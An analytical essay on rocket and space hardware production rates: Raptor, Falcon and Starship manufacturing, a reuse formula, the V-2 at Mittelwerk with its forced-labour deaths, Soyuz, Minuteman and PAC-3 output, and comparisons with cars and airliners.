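The RS-25, which has about the same thrust as a Raptor 2, is often compared with Raptor to show how slowly older companies build engines. It powered the Space Shuttle, and four now power the core of NASA's Moon rocket, the Space Launch System. In 2015 NASA gave the engine's manufacturer, Aerojet Rocketdyne, a $1.16 billion contract to restart production, with a goal of four engines a year.

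Raptor production was about 90 times the RS-25 goal by Kirasich's figure, and 20 times by the average of roughly 80 Raptors a year from 2023 to 2025. Both ratios compare factories with very different orders. NASA discards all four RS-25s on each flight and has never planned to fly the rocket much more than once a year, so it needs only four engines a year.

Low volume still affects how a company builds engines. With one engine due every three months, special tooling takes years to pay for itself, and workers have few chances to learn from repetition. That pace does leave time for long tests. NASA planned to run a development RS-25 for 500 seconds on 21 October 2026, according to a Space.com notice reposted by SunkenCiv (2026) in *Hot Fire! NASA Tests Powerful Artemis Moon Rocket Engine*.

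Blue Origin's BE-4 is closer to Raptor in purpose. It also burns methane, and it powers both Blue Origin's New Glenn and ULA's Vulcan. Each Vulcan uses two engines, which are discarded after one flight, while New Glenn has seven on a booster designed for reuse. A year with ten Vulcan launches and two new New Glenn boosters would need 34 engines, or one every 11 days, plus spares and test units. Because both rockets had failures in 2026, launches that year are a poor measure of how many BE-4s Blue Origin can build.

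## Upper stages and Starship vehicles as the limit on launches

Reuse has cut the number of new Merlins that SpaceX needs for each launch, but every launch still needs a new second stage. Falcon 9 flew 165 times in 2025, so SpaceX needed a new second stage every 2.2 days. According to SpaceX's registration statement, 157 of those launches used a booster that had flown before, so only eight needed a new one. The boosters' service limits had suggested between four and seven new boosters. Roughly two dozen boosters shared the 165 flights, about seven each.

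Over any long period, a partly reusable rocket can fly only as often as its maker builds the part that isn't reused. Stored stages can cover a busy month but soon run out. Doubling the number of flights per booster would have let SpaceX build four fewer boosters in 2025, but each additional launch would still have required another second stage.

### The reuse formula

The number of new stages or engines that a launch programme needs is

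new units per year = launches per year × Σ (units per stage ÷ flights per stage)

where Σ means adding up the bracket for every stage of the rocket. Flights per stage includes the first flight, so it is 1 for a stage that flies once. Falcon 9 averaged 20.6 launches per new booster in 2025, and the formula gives 165 × (9/20.6 + 1/1), or 237 new Merlins.

Starship has 33 Raptor engines on the booster and six on the upper stage, which SpaceX calls the ship. If SpaceX reused neither stage, 100 launches would take 100 boosters, 100 ships and 3,900 Raptors. The table shows what 100 launches take when SpaceX reuses the boosters.

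| Flights per ship | New ships | New Raptors, if boosters fly 10 times | New Raptors, if boosters fly 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (expended) | 100 | 930 | 633 |
| 10 | 10 | 390 | 93 |
| 100 | 1 | 336 | 39 |

Flying each ship ten times instead of once saves 90 ships per 100 launches, and going from ten flights to 100 saves only nine more. By then most of the new engines are for boosters, so making boosters last longer matters more than making ships last longer.

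The formula uses the average number of flights a stage makes, which can be far below its design life. If a ship is designed for 100 flights but has a 2% chance of being lost on each, it will make about 43 on average. The formula also assumes a fleet of constant size, so a company that is expanding its fleet needs more new vehicles than the formula gives.

### Falcon second stages

SpaceX builds both Falcon stages at Hawthorne. They have the same diameter, so they can share tooling. The registration statement's description of Falcon 9 details launches, landings and reflights but gives no production rate for second stages.

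The launch record is a good substitute for production figures, because SpaceX is unlikely to store dozens of second stages. SpaceX launched 31 in 2021, 61 in 2022, 96 in 2023, 134 in 2024 and 165 in 2025, a doubling time of 1.7 years. Production of few other kinds of large space hardware has grown so fast for so long. But the yearly increases were 30, 35, 38 and 31, so the growth was closer to linear than exponential. The growth from 2024 to 2025 alone gives a doubling time of 3.3 years.

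In 2026 even that growth seems to have stopped. SpaceX launched 40 Falcons in the first quarter, a rate of about 160 a year. A headline beside Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026) dates the year's 50th Starlink mission to 30 May, a rate of 122 a year, which is about the same as in 2025.

It isn't certain that second stages set this ceiling. The boosters probably didn't, because each flew about once every 53 days, and SpaceX has reflown one after nine. The launch pads probably didn't either. SpaceX used four main pads in 2025, one of them presumably for Starship, so each of the other three launched a Falcon about once a week, and SpaceX has launched twice from the same Florida pad within three days. The limit could still have been second stages or satellites, and SpaceX could have chosen to stop expanding production of both. It says it is moving its main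 production and development resources to Starship and expects demand for Falcon 9 to fall, which would make a bigger second-stage line a poor investment.

### From steel coil to launch pad

SpaceX makes Starships at Starbase, in a factory called Starfactory and the tall assembly halls beside it. Both stages are made of stainless steel, which arrives in coils. Workers cut a strip about 28 metres long from a coil and weld its ends together to make a ring nine metres across and a little under two metres high. They then weld several rings into a barrel, and reinforce the most heavily loaded barrels with internal ribs.

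Each stage holds liquid methane and liquid oxygen in two tanks, one above the other. The tanks share a dome between them, and another dome closes each outer end. A pipe runs down through the lower tank to carry propellant from the upper tank to the engines.

Starfactory can make many barrels and domes at once, but each vehicle takes up a whole berth while it is stacked. A ship is 52 metres tall, so a crane in a hall called a Mega Bay lifts each section into place while welders join it to the next. The side that faces the heat of re-entry also needs about 18,000 ceramic tiles, most of which workers press onto metal pins.

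Crews then test the vehicle. They fill its tanks with very cold liquid to check that the tanks hold pressure, then fit the engines and run a static fire, in which the engines burn while clamps hold the vehicle down. Ship 42 fired its six engines on 27 October 2026 (Wall 2026, *SpaceX fires up Starship upper stage ahead of landmark Flight 15*) and flew 17 days later. Booster 19, the first of the current version to fly, took 38 days, firing all 33 engines on 14 April and flying on 22 May.

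### Vehicles built and vehicles flown

Starship serial numbers are much higher than the number of vehicles SpaceX has finished. By mid-November 2026, its flights had reached Ship 42 and Booster 22, but only 22 ships and 13 boosters had flown. The table is based on the public flight record. It counts each vehicle in the year of its first flight and includes the short hops of 2020 and 2021.

| Year | Ships, first flights | Boosters, first flights | Examples of vehicles built but never flown |
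|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 0 | Ships 1, 3 and 4 |
| 2021 | 4 | 0 | Ships 16 and 20, Boosters 3, 4 and 5 |
| 2022 | 0 | 0 | Booster 8 |
| 2023 | 2 | 2 | Ship 26 |
| 2024 | 4 | 4 | |
| 2025 | 5 | 3 | Ship 36, Boosters 17 and 18 |
| 2026, to mid-November | 4 | 4 | |

Ground tests destroyed some of the vehicles in the last column. Ships 1, 3 and 4 burst, collapsed or exploded in early 2020, Ship 36 blew up on a test stand in June 2025, and Booster 18 ruptured that November. Others became obsolete before they flew. SpaceX stacked Ship 20 on Booster 4 in August 2021 as its first complete Starship, then retired both in favour of newer designs. It abandoned Ships 12 to 14 while they were still loose sections, because Ship 15 had so many improvements that the older ships were not worth finishing. A few of the missing numbers belonged to test tanks.

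SpaceX completed about nine Starship vehicles in 2021 and 11 in 2025, counting both flown and unflown ones. The dates are imprecise, since a ship that flew in February may have left the factory in December, but production has not shown the steady growth of Falcon's second stages. The later vehicles are bigger, and nearly all the ships carry a full heat shield, so the work of building them has grown more than the count. Even so, in its best years SpaceX has finished about six ships a year, or one every two months.

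The most recent numbers suggest a slower pace. Workers were finishing Ship 39 in September 2025. Ship 43 was in a Mega Bay in early October 2026, according to a NASASpaceflight video listing reposted in *Possible Florida Starship?* (SunkenCiv, 2026). That is four ships in about 13 months, while SpaceX was changing over to a new version.

### A ship a day

During the fourth Starship flight in June 2024, SpaceX quality manager Kate Tice spoke of "our long-term goal of producing one Ship per day" (Space.com, *SpaceX wants to build 1 Starship megarocket a day with new Starfactory*, 2024). Musk has since talked of 1,000 ships a year. Starting from six ships a year, production would have to double almost six times to reach one a day and more than seven times to reach 1,000 a year.

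Building one ship a day would require six Raptors a day for the ships alone. It would also require a new tile every five seconds, around the clock, and installers would have to fit the tiles just as fast. This is physically possible, and other industries make ceramic parts much faster, but SpaceX would need a different kind of tile line from one that makes about 300 tiles a day, enough for six ships a year.

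Assembly space is a separate problem, and SpaceX is building a much larger hall called Gigabay to deal with it. The company has said that it will have 24 work cells, each a berth where crews can assemble or refurbish a vehicle. The number of vehicles a hall can finish in a year is

vehicles per year = work cells × 365 ÷ days each vehicle spends in a cell

If all 24 cells in Gigabay held new ships, each ship could spend 24 days in its cell at a rate of one ship a day, or just under nine days at 1,000 ships a year. If each ship took 60 days, Gigabay could finish 146 a year, far more than SpaceX has built in any year. But boosters and refurbishment will take some of the cells, and crews still seemed to be assembling the building's cranes in October 2026.

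Launches to Earth orbit alone don't easily explain these targets. If each ship flew 100 times, a factory making one a day could support 36,500 launches a year. That production rate makes more sense if SpaceX expects to lose or discard many ships, or to send them to Mars, since a round trip would keep each one away for years. SpaceX may therefore meet its launch goals while building far fewer than one ship a day.

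### Starship in December 2026

Since its 12th flight in May, Starship has flown on 24 July, 28 September and 13 November. The last two flights each put 26 Starlink V3 satellites into orbit. SpaceX expects to fit up to 60 on a ship. If each satellite weighs 1,500 kilograms, as Quilty projected, each of those flights carried about 39 metric tons of satellites, well short of the 100 tons that SpaceX says this version can lift with both stages reused.

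Engine trouble has affected the boosters in particular. In July, only eight of the 13 engines meant to light for landing did so, and the booster hit the water hard (Spaceflight Now, *Starship returns to Earth; rocket splashes down north of Hawaii*, 2026). The September booster lost engines but still came down gently off the coast. SpaceX planned to catch the November booster, but a fuel-system alarm caused it to divert out to sea.

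In November, the launch tower caught Ship 42 after a flight of 22.5 hours and 14 orbits (Boyle, 2026, *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*). The next step is an inspection of its heat shield. No ship has yet flown to space twice, and the catch doesn't show how much work the tiles will need between flights. All four launches in 2026 used a new ship and a new booster, so Starship still counts as an expendable rocket in the formula.

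SpaceX has two pads at Starbase, but one was getting a new launch mount in October. Three more are under construction in Florida. Wall (2026) wrote in *'Things are going super well at 39A'* on 7 October that the first launch from Florida may be only a few months away. SpaceX might use Ship 43 for it. The company also plans a site in Louisiana.

### Whether production is really the limit

Vehicles did not limit Starship launches in 2024. At the June flight, another SpaceX manager, Jessie Anderson, said the company had ships and boosters "ready to launch or in testing for the next several flights". The next launch came four months later. SpaceX said its rocket had been ready since August and blamed the delay on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches.

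In May 2025 the FAA raised the limit at Starbase from five launches a year to 25. In February 2026 it also cleared up to 44 a year from Pad 39A in Florida, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship*. SpaceX had aimed for 25 flights in 2025 and made five. Its current rate of four or five a year is at most a fifth of what it is allowed at Starbase alone, so the number of permitted launches no longer limits it.

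In 2026 SpaceX launched a Starship every 58 days on average, about as often as it finishes ships in a good year. Production may therefore be limiting launches. A simpler explanation is that SpaceX needs about two months after each test to study the data, change the next vehicle and repair the pad. Four launches are too few to show which explanation is right. If SpaceX starts flying more often as soon as its engineers stop changing the design, the second will look more likely.

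Vehicle production will limit launches less once vehicles fly repeatedly. If SpaceX builds five ships and five boosters a year and each lasts for five flights, it can make 25 launches a year, the limit at Starbase. With 14 flights per vehicle, it could reach the combined limit of 69 at Starbase and Pad 39A. Building vehicles faster would then not allow more launches without more permits.

Refurbishment might limit launches before then. SpaceX has reflown two Starship boosters, one after 131 days and the other after 221, though both were an earlier version. At 131 days per turnaround, 25 launches a year would require nine boosters in rotation, and nine ships if ships take as long. The company hopes to refly vehicles in under an hour. Falcon 9 boosters still average more than seven weeks between flights after a decade of practice, though SpaceX hasn't needed to hurry most of them.

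Propellant supply is a minor constraint at 25 launches a year but a major one at thousands. A full Starship holds around 5,000 metric tons, or about 250 road tankers at 20 tons each. At 25 launches a year, that is 17 tankers a day. A pad launching daily would need one every six minutes, and ten such pads would provide only 3,650 launches a year. Nearly four fifths of the propellant is oxygen, which a plant at the launch site can extract from the air, so SpaceX plans to build such plants, along with others to liquefy methane. These plants would need a large power supply.

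SpaceX lists production, land and launch sites, propellant plants, power and FAA approval as requirements for its planned launch rate, but does not rank them. Apart from production, most of these depend on construction or on permission from outside the company, so faster assembly at Starfactory would not speed up the others.

For the next year or two, however, ship production may well be the tightest limit, because SpaceX says it can deploy its V3 satellites without reusing the ship. If Redmond switched entirely to V3s and kept its present output by mass, it would make about 1,400 a year. Launching those would take 23 flights with 60 satellites each, or 54 flights with 26 each, as carried so far. If SpaceX used each ship only once, it would have to build four to nine times as many ships a year as it ever has. If each ship flew five times, it would need five to 11 ships a year.

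## Rocket and missile production from the V-2 to the present

In the autumn of 1944, the German factory Mittelwerk was finishing more than 600 V-2 ballistic missiles a month, with concentration camp prisoners doing most of the work. It built nearly 6,000 in 15 months. The V-2 stood 14 metres tall and carried a one-ton warhead about 320 kilometres. SpaceX, by comparison, has never finished more than about six Starship upper stages in a year. The V-2 was far smaller and cruder than a Starship, but it had a pump-fed engine, a liquid oxygen tank and gyroscopic guidance.

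### The line under the mountain

Germany had planned to build V-2s at Peenemünde, its rocket research centre on the Baltic, and at two other plants. After British bombers hit Peenemünde in August 1943, the Nazi leadership moved production to a fuel depot in tunnels near Nordhausen, in central Germany. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp*, assembly began there in late December, four months after the first prisoners arrived.

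According to Grigorieff's *The Mittelwerk/Mittelbau/Camp Dora*, two railway tracks in one of the main tunnels served as parallel assembly lines. Each missile began as a centre section holding the two propellant tanks. Workers added the engine, tail and guidance compartment as it rolled about 700 metres south on rail trolleys, past cross-tunnels that supplied the subassemblies. At the end, a crane stood the missile upright in a chamber more than 15 metres high, because some final tests did not work with it lying flat.

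V-2 parts were not fully interchangeable, which made the assembly line run less smoothly. Workers had to match each combustion chamber to its pump and valves. Crews test-fired the engines before final assembly, and many of these tests took place at a quarry 128 kilometres away. Other parts came from subcontractors across Germany, which was being bombed. Many prisoners spent their shifts filing and remachining pieces to make them fit.

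| Month | V-2s | Month | V-2s |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1944 | 50 | September 1944 | 629 |
| February | 86 | October | 628 |
| March | 170 | November | 662 |
| April | 253 | December | 613 |
| May | 437 | January 1945 | 690 |
| June | 132 | February | 617 |
| July | 86 | March | 362 |
| August | 374 | Total | 5,789 |

The total agrees with the one in Mark Wade's *V-2*, an entry in an online space encyclopedia. The last eight months add up to 4,575 missiles, the same figure Grigorieff gives.

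Mittelwerk's monthly V-2 output grew more than twelvefold between January and September 1944, doubling every 2.2 months on average. Like Amazon's satellite plant at Kirkland, which grew almost as fast, Mittelwerk started from a low rate with most of its tools already paid for. Its machinery came from Peenemünde and the two other plants. Growth stopped once the line was running properly. Output averaged 640 a month from September to February, or one missile every 58 minutes if the plant ran 24 hours a day, six days a week. The specified rate of 900 a month would have required one every 42 minutes. An earlier plan had called for 2,000 a month from several factories combined.

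The table also shows an 80% drop between May and July 1944. The Holocaust Memorial Museum attributes disruption in this period to political interventions, prompted by the missile's slow technical progress, and to the aircraft company Junkers, which took over 40% of the tunnel space. By mid-March 1944, test crews in Poland had successfully launched 26 missiles, but only four had landed in the target area. Mittelwerk had already built about 200 by then. Like the Chinese satellite maker Genesat 80 years later, it had started series production before engineers had a working design.

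### Hours, price and failures

The size of the workforce gives a rough idea of the labour in each missile. By June 1944 about 5,000 prisoners and 2,500 free workers were working in the tunnels, according to figures Grigorieff takes from the historian Jens-Christian Wagner. Each worked 12-hour shifts six days a week, or about 312 hours a month. That comes to 6,300 hours per missile at August's output, and about 3,700 at the average output for the next six months.

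The estimate assumes a constant workforce and leaves out the hours worked by subcontractors and engine testers. Using the Holocaust Memorial Museum's upper figures of 6,000 prisoners and 3,000 German civilians raises the later number to 4,400. Practice cannot account for the whole improvement since August, because some of the hours in August were probably spent waiting for parts or correcting faults.

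The price per missile also fell, from 100,000 Reichsmarks in January 1944 to 50,000 in March 1945. Engineers describe such declines with a learning curve, in which the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. *Space Solar Power Review* (1982) gives a typical slope of 0.9 for rocket engines, meaning a 10% reduction per doubling, and 0.85 to 0.88 for structures. Mittelwerk's total doubled almost seven times after the first 50 missiles, so halving the price implies a slope of about 0.90. The match with the rocket engine figure may be a coincidence, because a price set between a state-owned company and the army, for work done largely by prisoners, is a poor measure of effort.

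The same article attributes most of the improvement between roughly the 10th and 1,000th units to a more settled production plan, with fewer design changes, less work done out of order and fewer missing parts. Mittelwerk's production plan was still largely unsettled when it passed its 1,000th missile at the start of June 1944. That summer it had no complete parts list, and draftsmen in the tunnels kept revising the plans.

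Early missiles had bad welds, poor soldering and faulty parts. Some prisoners risked execution by deliberately passing defective parts or leaving welds incomplete, but the Holocaust Memorial Museum doubts that these mostly individual acts explain the frequent failures. About one in eight of the V-2s fired at London failed (169 of 1,359). The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *V-2 with Meillerwagen* lists 1,115 V-2s that hit England and 1,524 that fell on continental Europe. These 2,639 missiles are 82% of the 3,225 that Wade lists as launched, and less than half of those built.

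The two sources disagree about how many V-2s were never launched. The Air Force museum says around 15%, whereas Wade's numbers imply 44%. Wade may have counted only combat launches and left out the many missiles the Germans fired in tests.

### The prisoners

Building the Mittelwerk factory killed far more people than running it. In the winter of 1943–44 prisoners blasted and cleared rock around the clock and slept in the same tunnels, in dust and fumes, with little water and oil barrels for toilets. Registered deaths rose from five in September 1943 to 669 in January 1944. By the beginning of April, when the factory had finished 306 missiles, nearly 6,000 prisoners had died or been sent away on transports of the extremely ill, most of whom did not survive.

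Conditions improved in the spring, when the survivors moved into barracks and the company needed careful work. It selected educated prisoners, mainly from western Europe, for the assembly line, and introduced bonus chits that prisoners could spend in a canteen. But the violence continued, and in June 1944 the directors had to tell German employees to stop beating and stabbing prisoners. The SS hanged people accused of sabotage from the crane in the final test chamber and made each shift watch.

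Neufeld (*"Wonder Weapons" and Slave Labor*, 2020) estimates that 20,000 to 25,000 of the 60,000 people sent to the Mittelbau camps died. He attributes at least 10,000 of those deaths to the V-2, about twice as many as V-2 strikes killed. Up to 10,000 more people may have died making V-2s and their parts elsewhere, though nobody has attempted a full count.

Neufeld's minimum works out at 1.7 deaths for every V-2 built. Grigorieff's figure is higher, at about six deaths for each operational missile, because he appears to divide all the deaths in the camp system by the 4,575 missiles built from August 1944. Those deaths include people who died digging other underground factories or during the evacuation in April 1945.

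These deaths also limit what can be concluded from the production figures. The figure of 3,700 hours per missile excludes the labour of enlarging the tunnels, and the SS could replace workers who died with others from its camps. Turning a fuel depot into a missile factory took four months, but that figure can't be used to estimate how long the work would take under conditions that didn't kill the builders.

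Work stopped on 1 April 1945, ten days before American troops arrived. The Americans shipped parts for 100 missiles to the United States. Soviet engineers then used some of the factory's facilities to assemble and repair V-2s, and the Soviet Union later moved many German specialists to its own territory.

### Sixty Soyuz rockets a year

The R-7, a large missile of Soviet design, first flew in 1957 and put Sputnik into orbit that October. A former aircraft factory in Kuibyshev, now Samara, took over series production and later built the space launchers derived from the R-7, including Soyuz. Production peaked at about 60 rockets a year in the early 1980s. One version, the Soyuz-U, flew 47 times in 1979, a record for a single type of rocket until Falcon 9 broke it in 2022.

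A Soyuz has one main engine on each of its four boosters, one on its central core and one on its upper stage, so 60 rockets a year took 360 engines, or nearly seven a week. That is about 50% more than the 237 new Merlins SpaceX needed for its 165 Falcon launches in 2025. The five Soyuz engines that fire at liftoff each have four combustion chambers fed by a single turbopump, so the 60 rockets needed 1,200 of these chambers.

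The Soviet military needed so many rockets partly because its Zenit spy satellites recorded images on film and returned to Earth with it, usually within about two weeks, and each replacement needed another rocket. Satellites with longer working lives reduced this demand during the 1980s, and the economic crisis after 1991 removed much of the rest. In the early 2000s the R-7 family was flying about ten times a year, a sixth of its former rate. In 2025 Russia made fewer than 20 orbital launches with rockets of all types.

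The Samara factory kept building the rocket throughout, which preserved the design and the skills, but it built fewer than before. Its peak shows that a factory can build large, expendable liquid-fuelled rockets at more than one a week for years. That peak came more than 20 years after the first flight, however, so it is not an example of a quick increase in production.

### Minuteman and the advantages of solid fuel

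The United States built its main nuclear missile much faster. The Air Force received approval to develop Minuteman, a three-stage missile kept in underground silos, in February 1958. The first complete missile flew three years later, and the first ones went on alert in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. By June 1965 there were 800 in silos, and by April 1967 the force had reached its full size of 1,000.

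From October 1962 to June 1965 the Air Force therefore installed about 25 Minuteman missiles a month. Production must have been somewhat higher, because crews also fired missiles in tests. It was still a small fraction of the V-2 rate, but a Minuteman weighed more than twice as much as a V-2 at launch and had intercontinental range.

Six main contractors shared the work on Minuteman. Thiokol, Aerojet and Hercules each made the motor for one stage, Autonetics made the guidance system, and Avco made the re-entry vehicle, which protects the warhead. Boeing assembled the missiles in Utah, where Thiokol and Hercules had motor plants. The companies could build all three stages at once, each with its own tooling and staff, and no single factory had to make every part of the missile. The Air Force has put the unit cost of a later version, Minuteman III, at $7 million.

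Solid fuel made this division of labour easier. To make a solid motor, workers pour a mixture of fuel and oxidiser into a strong case and leave it to harden into a rubbery solid. Burning the mixture produces the pressure inside the case, so the motor needs no turbopump, propellant valves or cooling channels, which take most of the precision work in a liquid engine. The missile leaves the factory already fuelled and can stand ready for years.

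Solid motors are also inspected differently. Each Mittelwerk engine had to be fired and adjusted, but firing a solid motor uses it up, so makers X-ray the motors for cracks and test-fire a few from each batch. This takes much less time on a test stand. However, a flaw in the cast propellant can ruin an entire motor, and a plant that mixes tons of explosive material needs widely spaced buildings and strict limits on how much each can hold. Raising output may therefore require more buildings and more ingredients, even if the missile itself is simple.

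Solid-fuel missiles last for years in storage, so the customer can stop buying them once it has enough. After 1967, new Minutemen mainly replaced older models. Production ended in 1978, and the Air Force still has about 400 Minutemen on alert.

### Patriot interceptors

Governments are now trying to increase missile production again. The PAC-3 MSE, a solid-fuelled interceptor for the Patriot air-defence system, destroys incoming missiles by colliding with them. Lockheed Martin, its manufacturer, delivered about 500 in 2024 and 620 in 2025. In September 2025 the US Army gave the company a $9.8 billion contract for 1,970 interceptors and associated equipment, or about $5 million per interceptor.

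In January 2026 Lockheed Martin and the Pentagon announced an agreement for a larger increase, from an annual capacity of about 600 missiles to 2,000 over seven years. At a steady growth rate, capacity would double every four years. The increase from 2024 to 2025 was faster, with a doubling time of 3.2 years, though it covers only one year. The 2,000 figure is a target for capacity, and Congress has to approve the money for the missiles year by year.

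The plan works only if several companies expand. Boeing makes the seeker that guides the interceptor in its last seconds, and L3Harris makes the solid motor. Lockheed Martin is adding to a line that already runs at its normal rate, so it cannot get the rapid early growth that Mittelwerk got from filling an empty factory.

### Comparing the four programmes

The four products range from a 29-ton missile to an interceptor that a few people could lift, so the next table gives the approximate mass of each as it leaves the factory. Liquid-fuelled rockets leave empty, but solid-fuelled missiles leave with their propellant, which makes up most of their weight. The tonnages for Minuteman and PAC-3 therefore overstate how much metal and electronics their makers produced.

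| Product and period | Units per year | Mass of each, metric tons | Metric tons per year | Main propulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-2, September 1944 to February 1945 | 7,680 (run rate) | 2.8, without warhead | 21,500 | 1 liquid engine |
| Soyuz family, early 1980s | 60 | 24 | 1,440 | 6 liquid engines |
| Minuteman, 1962 to 1965 | 300 | 29, with propellant | 8,700 | 3 solid motors |
| PAC-3 MSE, 2025 | 620 | 0.3, with propellant | 190 | 1 solid motor |

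By mass, Mittelwerk built rockets ten times as fast as Redmond now builds satellites. But mass is a poor measure of how much work these products take. Most of a V-2 was sheet metal, tanks and pipes, and its engine ran at about a twentieth of the chamber pressure of a Raptor, which allowed much looser tolerances and ordinary steel. A PAC-3 missile has a radar seeker, and around 180 tiny motors in its nose steer it into the target, so each kilogram takes much more precision work than a kilogram of V-2 did.

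These programmes suggest that a government that treats a rocket as urgent can raise output tenfold within a few years if it starts from a low rate. Germany did so in eight months, using forced labour and machinery taken from other plants. The United States went from an approved project to about 300 Minutemen a year in roughly five years without either method, by drawing on a large aerospace and chemical industry. Neither programme kept growing at that pace once its factories were running as planned. PAC-3 production, which starts from several hundred a year, is probably the better guide to how quickly an established line expands, although the United States could presumably go faster in a major war.

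All three of the older programmes also lost most or all of their volume when their customer stopped needing new rockets. V-2 production ended with the war, Soyuz output fell by about five sixths over two decades, and Minuteman's line closed once the silos were full and the replacements had been built. Given this history, a manufacturer will hesitate to pay for a factory that may have orders for only two or three years. The seven-year term of the PAC-3 agreement is meant to reduce that risk for Lockheed Martin and its suppliers, who have to invest in buildings and tools long before they reach 2,000 interceptors a year.

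## Space hardware output compared with cars and airliners

By mass, a large car plant builds about as much in a day as SpaceX's satellite factory in Redmond builds in a year. Redmond makes about 70 satellites a week at 575 kilograms each, or about 3,640 satellites and 2,093 metric tons a year. A typical car weighs around 1.6 metric tons, so a year's satellites weigh as much as about 1,300 cars. A plant that finishes one car a minute makes that many in just under 22 hours running continuously, or in less than a day and a half on two eight-hour shifts a day.

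The world's vehicle makers built 96.4 million vehicles in 2025, or about three every second, according to *Auto industry growth shifted east in 2025 amid global repositioning*, a release from their international association, OICA. At that rate, they built as many vehicles in about 20 minutes as satellites are built in Redmond in a year. All the payload launched into orbit worldwide in 2025 had a mass of approximately 2,600 metric tons, according to SpaceX, equal to about 1,600 cars. The total was 220 metric tons in 2012, so it has doubled every 3.7 years on average.

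### Airliners, jet engines and rocket stages

Airliners resemble space hardware more closely than cars do because they combine light structures, precise engines and heavy inspection. Airbus delivered 428 single-aisle A320-family jets in the first nine months of 2026, according to the company statement in ATC News' *Airbus reports Nine-Month 2026 results* (2026). Boeing delivered 367 of the competing 737, according to EconoTimes' *Boeing Delays Stable 737 Output at 47 a Month Into 2027* (2026). The LEAP, a jet engine that GE Aerospace builds with the French company Safran, powers the 737 MAX and many A320s. Forecast International's *Safran Revenue Up 15% in 2025, LEAP Deliveries Surge 28%* reports 1,802 LEAP deliveries in 2025.

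The masses in the table are approximate and exclude fuel. The airliner figures are scaled up from nine months of deliveries to a full year, and the car plant runs two eight-hour shifts a day, 250 days a year.

| Product | Units per year | Mass of each, metric tons | Metric tons per year | Interval between units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All road vehicles, 2025 | 96.4 million | 1.6 | 154 million | 0.3 seconds |
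| One car plant (illustrative) | 240,000 | 1.6 | 384,000 | 1 minute, while running |
| Airbus A320 family, 2026 | 571 | 48 | 27,000 | 15 hours |
| Boeing 737, 2026 | 489 | 45 | 22,000 | 18 hours |
| LEAP engine, 2025 | 1,802 | 2.9 | 5,200 | 4.9 hours |
| Starlink satellite, 2025–26 | 3,640 | 0.575 | 2,093 | 2.4 hours |
| Falcon second stage, 2025 | 165 | 4 | 660 | 2.2 days |
| Raptor 3, September 2025 to November 2026 | at least 130 | 1.7 | 220 | at most 2.7 days |

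Airliner deliveries can differ from production, much as satellite launches do. Airbus expects to deliver around 870 jets in 2026 but had delivered only 547 by the end of September. To reach its target, it would have to deliver about 108 a month in the last quarter, up from an average of 61 in the first nine months. Airbus is unlikely to build jets 77% faster in that quarter. It says its inventory has grown because it scheduled many of the year's deliveries for the end of the year, so many of those jets were probably well on the way to completion by September.

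If SpaceX made one Raptor a day, as a NASA official said it did in 2022, its output would be a fifth of the LEAP's by number and an eighth by mass. The flights since May 2026 show only that it has made at least 130 Raptor 3s a year, or 7% of the LEAP's number. LEAP output has kept rising, to 1,565 engines in the first nine months of 2026, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Safran annonce un nouveau bond de son chiffre d'affaires au 3e trimestre* (2026). It isn't obvious which engine is harder to make. Raptor works at a much higher pressure, but a LEAP has to run for thousands of hours between overhauls, while a Raptor burns for minutes on each flight. The gap in output is mostly due to demand, because airlines need thousands of engines and SpaceX has flown four Starships this year.

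SpaceX built about 14 Falcon second stages a month in 2025, a third of the 737's current delivery rate of 41 a month. The gap is much wider by mass, at 55 metric tons a month for the stages and about 1,800 for the 737s. A Falcon second stage is nearly as wide as a 737's fuselage, but it is roughly a third as long and has one engine, no wings and no cabin.

### Value and labour in each kilogram

The International Energy Agency (IEA) values the global car market at around $2.9 trillion a year. Dividing that by the 95.3 million vehicles sold in 2024 gives about $30,000 per vehicle, or $19 per kilogram. The figure for cars may be a little higher, because the vehicle count includes trucks and vans that the IEA's market estimate may exclude.

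Quilty Space estimates that the original Starlink V2 Mini cost $800,000 to build, or $1,100 a kilogram, nearly 60 times as much as a car. Airbus earned €36.7 billion from its commercial aircraft business in nine months and delivered 547 jets weighing roughly 30,000 metric tons, which gives about €1,200 a kilogram. That figure is somewhat high because the revenue includes services. The satellite figure is also a manufacturing cost, while the others are selling prices. Even so, a Starlink satellite seems to be worth about as much per kilogram as an airliner. A PAC-3 interceptor, at about $5 million for 0.3 metric tons, is worth about 15 times as much per kilogram as either.

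At Quilty's price, Redmond's yearly output is worth about $2.9 billion, the same as 96,000 cars. The car plant in the table makes 180 times as much as Redmond by mass, but only two and a half times as much by value.

Labour is harder to compare. An efficient car plant uses perhaps 25 hours of its own workers' time per car, or about one minute per kilogram. Mittelwerk used 3,700 hours per V-2, or 80 minutes per kilogram. No similar count is public for a Starlink satellite, but its $800,000 price sets an upper limit. If all of that went on labour at $80 an hour, each satellite would take 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 hours per kilogram. If labour at Redmond made up only a fifth of the cost, the time per kilogram would still be over 150 times the car plant's.

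### What makes a car line fast

A plant that puts 25 hours of work into each car and finishes one a minute needs 1,500 people working at once, each with about a minute's task. The line only runs smoothly if each task takes the same time on every car. Carmakers therefore fix the design before they order the tools, and save most changes for a new model. SpaceX similarly groups large changes into versions at Redmond. Raptor's design has been much less settled, with three versions in about ten years. Regulators have to approve changes to airliners and jet engines, so those designs are more firmly fixed than anything SpaceX builds.

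A fixed design makes it worthwhile to buy tools that do only one job, such as the dies that press a sheet of steel into a door. A $100 million set of tools would add $200 to the cost of each car over a run of 500,000. Over three years of Starlink production at the present rate, it would add about $9,200 to each satellite, or a little over 1% of the satellite's cost. Over three years of Raptor production at 130 engines a year, it would add $256,000 to each engine. Satellite production is already large enough to justify special tools, but it would be hard to justify them for engines at that rate. This may be one reason SpaceX 3D-prints so many Raptor parts.

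Suppliers also have to keep up with the assembly line. A car plant that runs out of seats stops within hours, so seat makers often build factories next door, sized to meet the plant's demand. Space companies have rarely bought enough parts for suppliers to do this. SpaceX makes about 80% of Starship in-house and builds most major satellite assemblies itself. This lets it plan the production rates together, but it has to pay for all the capacity.

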